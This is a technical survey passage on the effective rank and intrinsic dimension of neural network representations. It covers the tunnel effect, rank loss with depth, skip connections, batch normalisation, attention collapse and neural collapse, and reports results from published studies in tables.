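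Rounding errors matter most when the cut-off is low and the spectrum has no gap. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the gradients of language models, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the loss. They projected the gradients onto the space spanned by the model's features and calculated the covariance matrix. Its threshold rank was 269 with a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ on the singular values and 299 with a cut-off of 10⁻⁵. The researchers switched to the stable rank because of this sensitivity to the cut-off. These ranks are for gradients, but the threshold rank of a feature matrix would be just as sensitive if its spectrum had a long, smooth tail. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.59 between the rank of the features and the length of the input. Each token adds a row to the feature matrix, so a longer text can have a higher rank without being any more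 complex.

### Linear rank and intrinsic dimension

All these figures count linear directions, which can outnumber the coordinates needed to locate a point (the intrinsic dimension). The gap is small for the circle in the earlier example, but it can be much larger. The points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) form a curve, and the single number t locates each of them. If t is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, the points have equal variance in 100 directions, so the participation ratio is 100.

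Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied this distinction to the layers of image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). They used the TwoNN estimator, which measures the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that scale on a d-dimensional surface, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so the inverse of that average estimates d. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is on average only about 5% farther away than the first.

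Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the TwoNN estimate generally rose in the early layers and then fell. It peaked between 100 and 120 in the VGG and ResNet families. In the last hidden layer, it ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates in that layer made fewer errors on test images (correlation 0.94). For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the TwoNN estimate was about 18, while the variance rank at 90%, calculated on standardised units, was about 200. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the features lie on curved surfaces of low dimension.

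Later work supports the curvature but not the rise in dimension. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) found highly curved surfaces at the output layer of every network it examined. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as nearly all standard layers do.

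Schulte and Rügamer traced the apparent rise in intrinsic dimension in language models to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved apart by similar amounts, so the ratios of their distances approached 1 and the estimates rose. In both image classifiers and language models, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret them as a sign of how widely the variance is spread over linear directions. On this view, the profile that Ansuini and colleagues found is real but closer to an effective rank than to an intrinsic dimension.

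The proof rules out a rise, but it does not show whether the fall in the late layers is a true loss of dimension. TwoNN cannot show this either, because it is also sensitive to noise. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, noise made TwoNN's estimates much too high on simulated data whose true dimension was known.

### Directions with little variance

Ansuini and colleagues also showed that a useful direction may have very little variance. They brightened all the pixels in each 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit from MNIST by the same random amount, between 0 and 100. The TwoNN estimate for the images fell from about 13 to about 3, but a small network trained on them still reached about 98% accuracy.

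The brightness shift has a variance of about 653,000 along the direction in which all pixels change together. If the original pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the digits had a total variance of at most 196, or 0.03% of the shift's variance. With a threshold of τ = 0.001 on eigenvalues, the input matrix would then have a threshold rank of 1, and that one direction would be useless for telling the digits apart.

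A network can recover the digits because a unit whose weights add up to zero ignores any change that is the same for all pixels. Later layers can likewise ignore an unhelpful direction in their own input, and large weights can amplify what remains. A weight of 1,000 turns a variance of 10⁻⁶ into a variance of 1. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) suggests that the measured dimension sometimes rises in the early layers because the network removes the stretch along directions like the shared pixel change.

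An experimenter can test whether the directions below a cut-off matter by removing them from a layer's features, passing the result through the rest of the network and measuring the change in accuracy.

### How to report a rank

A reported rank can be reproduced and compared if it comes with the following details:

1. **Layer and matrix:** the point of measurement (before or after the activation function and any normalisation), the numbers of rows and columns, and the treatment of image positions or tokens.
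2. **Inputs:** the data set, whether the network trained on these examples, and how many come from each class.
3. **Preparation:** any centring, standardising of units or rescaling of rows, and the numerical format.
4. **Estimator:** the formula, whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues, and any threshold.
5. **Stability:** the rank with half as many examples and, for a threshold rank, with cut-offs ten times higher and lower.

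For example, a complete report might read: "threshold rank 9 of 512 (covariance eigenvalues, τ = 0.001); last hidden layer after ReLU; 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 per class; centred, not standardised; float32 features, 64-bit covariance; the rank is also 9 with 5,000 images or with τ = 0.01, but 14 with τ = 0.0001." A plot of the whole spectrum is even better, because readers can then apply other estimators.

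## Where in a trained network the rank falls

Masarczyk and colleagues found that the rank fell steeply after roughly the first third of the layers in the plain image classifiers they studied. A linear probe at that depth could already predict the classes almost as well as the whole network. They called the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Later studies found a similar split in many small image classifiers, but in some transformers the rank stays high or rises towards the output.

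### Probes and ranks at every layer

Masarczyk and colleagues compared VGG networks and ResNets with fully connected networks of up to 12 hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each block in their ResNets had two convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. They trained the networks on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. CINIC-10 keeps the classes of CIFAR-10 and adds 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs.

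After training, they fitted a linear probe to each layer's features and calculated the layer's threshold rank from the covariance eigenvalues, with τ = 0.001. In the ResNets, they did this only at the second layer of each block. The table gives the first layer at which probe accuracy, averaged over three runs, reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Data set | Layers | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
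|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 34 | 17 | 17 |

In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the threshold rank on CIFAR-10 fell to about ten in the layers after the split. In the same layers of VGG-19, the features of each class drew together while the class means moved apart. This would explain a rank of about ten, since ten tight clusters vary mainly in the nine directions that separate their means. The fully connected network was trained without weight decay, so the drop does not depend on it.

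ResNet-34's rank varied less regularly across layers. It stayed above the ranks of the other two networks and spiked at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last group of blocks. On CIFAR-10, this spike came nine layers after the probes had reached 95% of the final accuracy.

### Why a tunnel is not the same as a low rank

The tunnel starts at the layer where the probe reaches the chosen share of the final accuracy, regardless of rank. In plain networks the rank usually falls inside the tunnel, but it can also rise, as it does in ResNet-34.

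Where the tunnel starts can also depend on the share of the network's final accuracy that a probe must reach. Raising this share from 95% to 98% moves the start of ResNet-34's tunnel on CIFAR-10 from layer 20 to layer 29, but leaves VGG-19's where it was. Even under the 95% criterion, the tunnel can improve accuracy. If a network's final accuracy is 90%, a probe meets the criterion at 85.5%. It then makes 14.5 errors per 100 images and the whole network makes 10, so the tunnel may still remove almost a third of the errors.

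Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, rejected the 95% criterion because it ignores data from outside the training set. They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer whose features gave the best probe accuracy on other data sets, if accuracy declined after that layer. In a 17-layer VGG variant trained on 32 × 32 images, this accuracy fell from layer 9 onwards, but the probe for the original classes did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. The two definitions put the start of the tunnel five layers apart, and neither uses rank.

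### What makes the tunnel longer

If the tunnel were spare capacity, a larger network should have more of it. Masarczyk and colleagues first tested this by varying depth. In fully connected networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so every added layer became part of the tunnel. In both VGG-16 and VGG-19, the tunnel began at layer 7.

The ResNets fit this pattern less closely. ResNet-18 split at layer 13 and ResNet-34 at layer 20, so the 16 additional layers extended the extractor by seven layers and the tunnel by nine. Masarczyk and colleagues concluded that networks use a fixed capacity for a task regardless of their depth, but their ResNet results only partly support this.

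Width had a smaller effect. The table shows the layer at which the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every layer had a quarter of the usual number of channels, the usual number, or twice the usual number.

| Network | Quarter width | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

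Widening the narrowest networks shortened the extractor in every case, perhaps because a wider layer can compute more features at once. Doubling the usual width did not shorten it further, and in ResNet-34 it lengthened the extractor again. The VGG differences are only one layer, no larger than the difference between two sets of results in the same paper, where VGG-19's split on CIFAR-100 is at layer 8 in one set and layer 9 in the other.

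The number of classes had a clearer effect, especially in ResNet-34. Using all ten CINIC-10 classes instead of three moved that network's split from layer 9 to layer 17. On CIFAR-10, the same change moved it only from layer 19 to layer 21. With 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the split came at layer 30. In VGG-19, the split also came later with more classes, but by no more than one layer within each data set.

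Removing classes also removes their images, so these subsets cannot separate the effect of class count from that of sample size. Masarczyk and colleagues ruled out sample size because VGG-19 had the same split on CINIC-10 as on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 had an earlier one, even though CINIC-10 has many more training images. However, CINIC-10 also contains different images.

Harun and colleagues separated the two factors with ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained an 11-layer VGG variant on 10,000 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Increasing the images per class from 100 to 700, with all 100 classes, changed the tunnel relatively little. They measured tunnel strength as the drop in probe accuracy on other data sets from the best layer to the last hidden layer. Because this measure differs from the 95% criterion, the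 agreement on class count is more convincing than a repeat of the original experiment would have been.

In the same study, where the tunnel started depended on the training images. In the 17-layer VGG variant, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32 × 32 images but only layers 13 to 16 with 224 × 224 images. Random cropping and flipping during training moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22 in one network, and from block 11 to block 15 in another.

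Pooling, which shrinks the grid of positions between groups of convolutional layers, also affected whether a tunnel formed. On 32 × 32 images, an 11-layer VGG variant with five pooling steps had a tunnel from layer 7 to layer 10, but it had none with the first two steps removed. Each step halves the grid's width and height, so five steps reduce a 32 × 32 grid to a single position, while three leave a 4 × 4 grid. A tunnel may therefore be partly the result of an architecture that pools too much for small images.

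Harun and colleagues rated the tunnel as strong in 39 of their 64 networks, medium in 13, weak in 8 and negligible in 4. Every network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 had one. They also tested eight widely used networks, some trained with labels and some without, on the full 1,000-class ImageNet data set. Most had no tunnel, but both versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one.

These results complicate the view that the tunnel is redundant. Masarczyk and colleagues linked the tunnel to overparameterisation. Harun and colleagues agreed that more parameters per training image strengthened it, but in their analysis this effect was minor compared with those of class count, image resolution, and random cropping and flipping. They did not measure rank. Their evidence of compression came from two-dimensional plots, in which the late layers of a network trained on small images had much tighter class clusters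 than those of the same network trained on large images.

### Skip connections and vision transformers

The ResNets' higher ranks could come from their skip connections. A block with a skip connection outputs h + F(h), where h is its input and F is the function its layers compute, so any direction in h is kept unless F cancels it. A block without one outputs only F(h), so a direction that F ignores is lost to all later layers.

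Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 without skip connections on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier than in the standard versions, and the rank no longer spiked at layer 29, so the skip connections explain the spike. They do not explain the whole difference from VGG-19, because even after their removal the threshold rank stayed higher than in the VGG networks.

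Skip connections had a much larger effect in vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each as a vector, or token. Each block mixes information between tokens and then transforms each token separately, normally with a skip connection around both steps. *Representations Have Trajectories* compares nine-block transformers with and without these connections, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives the entropy rank of each block's features, averaged over eight networks of each type and calculated from the features' singular values on a subset of the training images.

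| Block | With skip connections | Without skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 39.7 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 76.9 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 75.1 | 13.5 |

The average rank of the last block fell with depth in networks without skip connections, but changed little in networks with them. For networks of three, six and nine blocks, it was 29.7, 22.9 and 13.5 without skip connections, and 72.7, 71.2 and 75.1 with them. The ranks varied widely between runs, with standard deviations in the last block of about 11 without skip connections and 24 with them.

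The transformers without skip connections had low ranks, but they also learned the classes poorly. Their average test accuracy was 68% with three blocks and 49% with nine, and two of the eight nine-block networks did no better than chance, with features that varied along essentially one direction. Their low ranks therefore do not indicate a tunnel like VGG-19's, where the rank fell after the classes had become easy to separate.

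The entropy ranks near 75 are also hard to compare with the threshold rank of about ten in VGG-19. The entropy rank on unsquared singular values is very sensitive to weak directions, so a transformer block with an entropy rank of 75 could still have a threshold rank near the number of classes. The stable rank, which depends little on weak directions, was only 7.3 in the last block with skip connections and 2.5 without.

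*TGO-I* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) reports a stronger counterexample in a vision transformer. It is stronger because they used covariance eigenvalues, which give weak directions less weight. They trained a 12-block network with 384 units per token on ImageNet-100 and calculated the entropy rank of the centred features for 1,000 validation images. The rank was higher in deeper blocks than in early ones, and it grew during training in nearly every layer. It was highest in the final class token, an extra vector that collects information from the whole image for the classifier.

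For the blocks, each of the 197 tokens per image formed its own row, so differences between patches of the same image could have raised the rank. This cannot explain the high rank of the class token, since each image has only one. The number of classes may partly explain it, because the means of 100 classes can span 99 directions. Features that had shrunk to one point per class could therefore still span about a quarter of the 384 available. The experiment covers a single network, but it shows that supervised training does not always produce a low rank near the output.

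### Training without class labels

If class labels cause the late drop in rank, networks trained without labels should have different profiles, because nothing in their objective favours a number of directions equal to the number of classes. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues calculated RankMe at every layer of seven video and multimodal transformers and found no common profile. The rank rose near the end in the video model V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video's features, and in Qwen3-VL and LCO, which produce embeddings of text and images or video. The models also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of labels.

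Some differences do follow the training objective. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares five vision transformers and finds that most build up their features fairly evenly across layers. The exception is AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones and has a bottleneck in its middle layers. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), the entropy rank changed differently with depth in each of four encoders. For most of the depth, it was highest in the encoder whose objective explicitly rewards variance in every unit and penalises correlations between units.

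Another measurement is the number of feature directions a probe needs. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) restricts probes for scene geometry to a few directions of each layer's features. In DINOv2, which learns by matching the outputs of two copies of itself, eight directions worked nearly as well as all of them up to layer 11, but were not enough from about layer 12 onwards. MAE, which reconstructs missing patches, needed more than eight at almost every depth, although 64 were usually enough for both models. The compact features in DINOv2 were therefore in the earlier layers, the reverse of VGG-19. This method counts only the directions useful for one task, so the features as a whole may have a much higher rank.

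Probes on pretrained transformers do not suggest a long tunnel either. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision transformers on 18 data sets and found that the best features most often came from the last block, usually from activations inside the block rather than its output. Performance could still have plateaued before the last block, and the probes did not measure rank.

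### How early the rank falls

In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the threshold rank of the deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, when the network had seen at most 9,600 of the 50,000 training images. Their rank stayed low for the rest of the 160 epochs, while the rank of the early layers tended to rise. The boundary between these early and deeper layers matched the start of the tunnel.

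Masarczyk and colleagues also compared the network's weights at intervals of ten epochs and found that the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. Even these small changes were necessary, since resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values sharply reduced accuracy.

Sciandra and colleagues found an early split between layers using another measure, the variance within classes divided by the variance between classes. They tracked this ratio in fully connected, VGG and ResNet classifiers, comparing each layer's ratio with its value after the first epoch. It tended to rise in the early layers and fall in the late ones. Most layers settled into one of these patterns early in training, although some in the middle switched between them during the first few epochs. This confirms when the split happens but not when the rank drops, because the features of each class can become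 more compact while still spanning as many directions.

Rank can drop early in some layers and gradually in others, as it did in a convolutional network without skip connections in *Representations Have Trajectories*. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing, but its entropy rank on singular values was already down to 13.5 in the lowest-ranked layer. The average across all layers was 166. After 300 epochs, the accuracy was 90.4%, the lowest rank was 10.4 and the average had fallen to 33.

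Neural collapse cannot explain the drop in rank during the first 75 steps, because it develops late in training, after the network has fitted its training images. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out symmetrically. This may keep the rank low or reduce it further, but the cause of the early drop must already be present in the untrained network or act during its first updates. *Data representations in non-stationary optimization* (Masarczyk, 2025) describes how a later search for the tunnel's origins in the training dynamics led to the softmax function.

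## How depth lowers rank before any training

An untrained network loses effective rank with depth because each layer applies another matrix to the previous layer's output. For any two matrices, rank(AB) ≤ min(rank A, rank B). If B maps the space onto fewer dimensions, applying A afterwards cannot restore the lost ones.

In a neural network, the matrices to multiply are the layers' Jacobians. A function's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of its local slopes, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The layer φ(Wx + b) has the Jacobian DW, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of φ at each unit. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is silent. By the chain rule, a network of L layers has the Jacobian

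J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

and adding a layer can lower its rank or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

### Multiplying random matrices

Without an activation function, the exact rank usually stays the same, because a product of full-rank square matrices also has full rank. But the singular values spread out. If ten layers each stretch the same direction by a factor of 2 and leave the others unchanged, their product stretches that direction 1,024 times as much as the others. The strongest directions of random matrices do not align exactly, but the singular values still spread further apart with each added layer.

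The table shows how depth lowers the effective rank of products of 512 × 512 matrices with independent Gaussian entries. The ranks are approximate because they come from the distribution that the singular values approach as the matrices get larger.

| Matrices multiplied | Exact rank | Entropy rank, singular values | Entropy rank, squared singular values | Participation ratio, squared singular values |
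|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 412 | 311 | 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 343 | 223 | 171 |
| 5 | 512 | 226 | 120 | 85 |
| 10 | 512 | 143 | 68 | 47 |
| 20 | 512 | 82 | 36 | 24 |

For a product of L matrices of width n, the participation ratio is about n/(L + 1). Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that, in the wide limit, the entropy rank also falls with each matrix added to the product. They found that the singular values of 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 matrices already follow the limiting distribution closely.

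With enough factors, a single direction dominates. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, give the long-run rate for independent Gaussian Jacobians of width n. The kth singular value shrinks relative to the largest by an average factor per layer of

exp(½[ψ((n − k + 1)/2) − ψ(n/2)]),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. They describe the resulting fall to rank one as exponential, but in a wide network it is very slow. With 512 units, the smallest singular value loses about 98% per layer relative to the largest and the 257th about 29%, but the second loses only 0.1%. It would take about 7,000 layers to push the second below a thousandth of the first. At ordinary depths, multiplication therefore weakens the tail of the spectrum and leaves dozens of strong directions.

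ReLU also lowers the exact rank of the Jacobian. With random weights, about half the units output zero for any given input, so the first layer cuts the rank from 512 to about 256. Later layers also pass about 256 directions each, so they barely lower the exact rank further, but the effective rank keeps falling.

### Why the feature matrix can behave differently

A Jacobian J describes how a layer responds to small changes around one input, whereas a feature matrix describes how the layer's outputs vary across the whole data set. In a linear network without biases, the feature matrix is the input matrix multiplied by Jᵀ, so its rank cannot exceed that of J. In a nonlinear network, each input has its own Jacobian, and the features together can span more dimensions than the rank of any one of them.

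Suppose the input is a single number x, and 100 ReLU units compute max(0, x − b) with a different b for each unit. The Jacobian has one column, so its rank is at most 1. The feature matrix can still have rank 100, because as x varies, the features trace a path that changes direction at each b. The chain rule therefore does not force a late layer's feature matrix to have low rank.

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines two ranks that obey the product rule in nonlinear networks. The Jacobian rank of a function is the highest rank its Jacobian reaches at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them. A network with a ten-unit hidden layer therefore has a bottleneck rank of at most ten. The bottleneck rank is always at least as large as the Jacobian rank.

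The rule that multiplying by another matrix cannot raise rank holds only for exact rank. Suppose A scales two directions by 1 and 0.01, and B scales the same two by 0.01 and 1. With a cut-off at a tenth of the largest singular value, each matrix has a threshold rank of 1. Their product scales both directions by 0.01, so its threshold rank is 2. Therefore, even though exact rank cannot rise from layer to layer, a fall in measured rank is an empirical finding.

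### Measurements on ImageNet models

Feng and colleagues' principle of rank diminishing, which is based on the chain rule, states that neither the Jacobian rank nor the intrinsic dimension of the features can increase with depth. It requires that the inputs lie on a smooth surface (a manifold), that every layer be smooth almost everywhere, and that each layer depend only on the output of the one before. A block with a skip connection counts as one layer. The principle allows both quantities to stay constant, as they would if every layer copied its input. A second theorem states that the intrinsic dimension must drop if, almost everywhere, the input can move in some direction without changing the output.

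Computing the full Jacobians of ResNet-50 for one image took more than 150 gigabytes of graphics memory and several days, so Feng and colleagues tested large networks using only the columns for a central patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, which limits the rank to 768. On ImageNet images, the threshold rank of this partial Jacobian fell with depth in all six networks: two ResNets, two networks built from fully connected layers and two vision transformers. In a 50-layer linear network with 1,000 random units per layer, the ranks of the Jacobian and of the features' covariance matrix both declined exponentially.

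Training may also have lowered the ranks of the ImageNet models, so they do not isolate the effect of multiplication as the linear network does. Feng and colleagues estimated how many directions are needed in the ImageNet models' final features by finding the smallest number of leading principal components that preserved 95% of the original accuracy.

| Network | Units in final features | Components needed |
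|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 |
| ViT-T | 192 | 109 |

Feng and colleagues call the final features of all six networks low-rank. The label is fair for ResNet-50, which needs 6% of its directions for classification, but less apt for ViT-T, which needs 57%. These figures do not show how the variance is distributed.

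### The volume conjecture

Huh and colleagues conjectured that depth also makes training more likely to find low-rank solutions, because a larger proportion of a deeper network's possible weight settings give low-rank features. In linear networks, this effect would not come from a difference in expressive power, since five square weight matrices in a row can represent exactly the same functions as one. But a random choice of the five produces a different mix of those functions than a random choice of one.

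They tested this by drawing 4,096 sets of random weights for networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, each 32 units wide, and passing 256 random inputs through them. For each network they calculated the Gram matrix of cosine similarities between the features of every pair of inputs, then took the logarithm of its entropy rank, so a difference of 0.7 means a factor of two in rank. These values shifted lower with every increase in depth, in linear and ReLU networks and with both normal and uniform weights.

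Deeper networks still had lower rank after training on regression tasks, even though the networks reached zero training error and their rank moved towards that of the underlying task. In linear networks, the same pattern appeared with five different optimisers. It also appeared when Huh and colleagues picked the best of 100,000 random networks, so gradient descent cannot be its only cause.

When Huh and colleagues gave shallow linear networks the low-rank starting distribution of a 32-layer one, the shallow networks still tended to finish with higher ranks, so the starting weights are not the only cause. These results support the idea that depth biases networks towards low rank, but they do not establish that volume is the reason, because depth also changes the path that training takes. The measured volume also depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from. Huh and colleagues later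 added linear layers to image classifiers to exploit the bias, which often improved accuracy.

### Local rank

The Jacobian rank of a whole function is the highest rank its Jacobian reaches at any input, which may be far above the rank at a typical input. Patel and Shwartz Ziv defined the local rank of a layer as the average rank of its Jacobian over the data, measured before the activation function. In practice, they count the singular values above a cut-off ε. Because ε does not scale with the largest singular value, the local rank can fall simply because all the singular values shrink.

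In a three-layer network trained on synthetic Gaussian data and a four-layer network trained on MNIST, both with 200 units per hidden layer, the local rank of every layer dropped markedly late in training. Because the depth did not change, this drop is in addition to any rank lost from multiplying random matrices.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so its Jacobian changes only at the boundaries. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) connected local rank to the density of these boundaries, proving that networks with low-dimensional features have a lower density of them near the data.

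### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit to a fixed variance across the examples in a training batch, usually after subtracting the unit's mean. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues showed in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) that this keeps the features of a random linear network from collapsing onto one line, however deep the network is. They proved that the threshold rank is at least of order √d for a network of width d. For 512 units, √d is about 23, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

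Rescaling works because a rank of one would require every pair of units to be perfectly correlated. Random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative keep breaking these correlations, and the fixed variances prevent a few units from dominating the others. The proof assumes full-rank inputs, zero-mean random weights and a skip connection around a weak branch. In simulations with up to 256 units and a million layers, the √d pattern also held without the skip connection.

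Experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, link this rank to how well a network trains. Daneshmand and colleagues built ReLU networks with 128 units per layer and measured the rank of the last hidden layer by counting the singular values above about 10⁻⁵ times the largest. The rank collapsed with depth in networks without normalisation, and those with more than ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 epochs. Normalisation kept the rank high, and 32-layer networks that used it still trained well.

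Changing the rank directly had a similar effect. A short preliminary phase that raised the rank let deep networks train without normalisation. Drawing only positive weights, with the same variance, lowered the rank of normalised networks and left VGG-19 and ResNet-50 unable to fit CIFAR-10. The second test is weaker evidence because all-positive weights change more than the rank.

Daneshmand and colleagues also found that training largely preserved the initial rank. This seems to conflict with Masarczyk and colleagues' observation that rank fell within 75 steps in VGG-19. Different ways of estimating rank may explain part of the discrepancy, because Daneshmand and colleagues tested VGG-19 with PyTorch's default cut-off, which is much lower than the one Masarczyk and colleagues used.

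### Skip connections

A skip connection lets directions bypass a block by changing the block's Jacobian from J to I + βJ, where I is the identity matrix and β scales the block's own output. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured the Jacobian's entropy rank, which is computed from its singular values, in untrained 48-block networks of width 256. The rank collapsed without skip connections. With a skip around every fourth block, it fell from block to block but jumped back up at each skip, and with a skip around every block, it declined smoothly.

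Skip connections alone do not always prevent rank collapse. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that linear networks with skip connections still approach rank one as depth grows without limit, if β stays fixed and nothing normalises the features. Huh and colleagues found that the rank of linear networks with skip connections levelled off after eight layers, but they tested only up to about 30 layers.

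Everett attributes such differences to the size of the branch's Jacobian relative to the identity. If normalisation comes before the branch, each branch adds a similar amount to a growing total, so the ratio shrinks and the rank levels off. If normalisation comes after the addition, it resets the total, so the ratio stays constant and the rank collapses. Setting β to 1/√48 (about 0.14) in the 48-block network preserved the rank throughout.

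However, preserving rank with a small β can mean making less use of depth, because most of the signal then bypasses most of the branches and the network acts more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one.

### Collapse in pure attention

Transformers have another source of rank loss. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation. Repeated averaging makes these vectors more alike. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that if the weights are small enough and there are no skip connections or feed-forward layers, the matrix of token vectors approaches a rank-one matrix with identical rows as depth increases.

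The collapse accelerates because similar tokens receive similar attention weights, so the next layer averages them more evenly. Let r be the distance of the token matrix from a matrix with identical rows. Each layer reduces r to at most a constant times r³. With a constant of 1 and r = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three.

Dong and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on passages from Wikipedia. Removing the skip connections made rank collapse rapidly before and after training. Feed-forward layers slow the collapse in theory but did not seem to help in these tests, perhaps because they had never been trained on inputs from a network without skips. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, does not prevent the collapse.

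This rank is measured across the tokens of one input, not across the examples in a data set. The tokens of each image could all become identical while different images still produced vectors in hundreds of directions.

### Why the number of classes remains unexplained

Under the product argument, rank depends on width and depth but not on the number of classes. For a product of 19 random square matrices of width 512, the participation ratio of the squared singular values would be about 26. Doubling the width would double this value, and adding more matrices to the product would lower it, with no reason for it to level off near ten.

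The shape of the spectrum is also evidence that random multiplication alone does not explain the low rank of trained late layers. Random products have singular values that decline smoothly, whereas ten tight class clusters leave a gap after the ninth. The timing is further evidence, since the late layers of VGG-19 reached a threshold rank near ten only after training had begun. Random multiplication may give training a low-rank starting point, but a limit that matches the number of classes must come from the labels, which do not influence the initial weights.

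## How class labels, weight decay and depth set the rank

Training can reduce a layer's rank to about the number of classes by moving all the examples of each class to nearly the same point. Weight decay and depth can lower the rank further, because a network can separate ten classes in as few as two dimensions.

### Neural collapse and the limit of K − 1

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers on seven data sets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this phase, the last-hidden-layer features of each class moved closer to their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The final classifier's weight vectors lined up with these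 means, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(K − 1), the widest separation possible for K equally spaced directions. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, those of four form a regular tetrahedron, and those of ten are about 96 degrees apart.

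The rank follows from this geometry. Let m₁, …, m_K be the class means after centring, with equally many examples in each class. They add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others, and the rank is at most K − 1. If each mean has squared length c, the inner product of two different means is −c/(K − 1). The K × K matrix of all these inner products is therefore

cK/(K − 1) × (I − 11ᵀ/K),

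where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. This matrix turns the column of ones into zero and stretches every perpendicular direction by the same factor, so the class means have exactly K − 1 non-zero singular values, all equal. Repeating each mean once per training example only rescales them.

For ten classes, each of the nine directions holds a ninth of the variance. The threshold rank, the variance rank at 95% or 99%, the entropy rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank are then all 9. (With 100 classes, the variance rank at 95% would be 95, and the others 99.)

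Shrinking each class to a point is enough to limit the rank to K − 1. The equal angles keep the rank from being lower, and they are the more fragile part of neural collapse.

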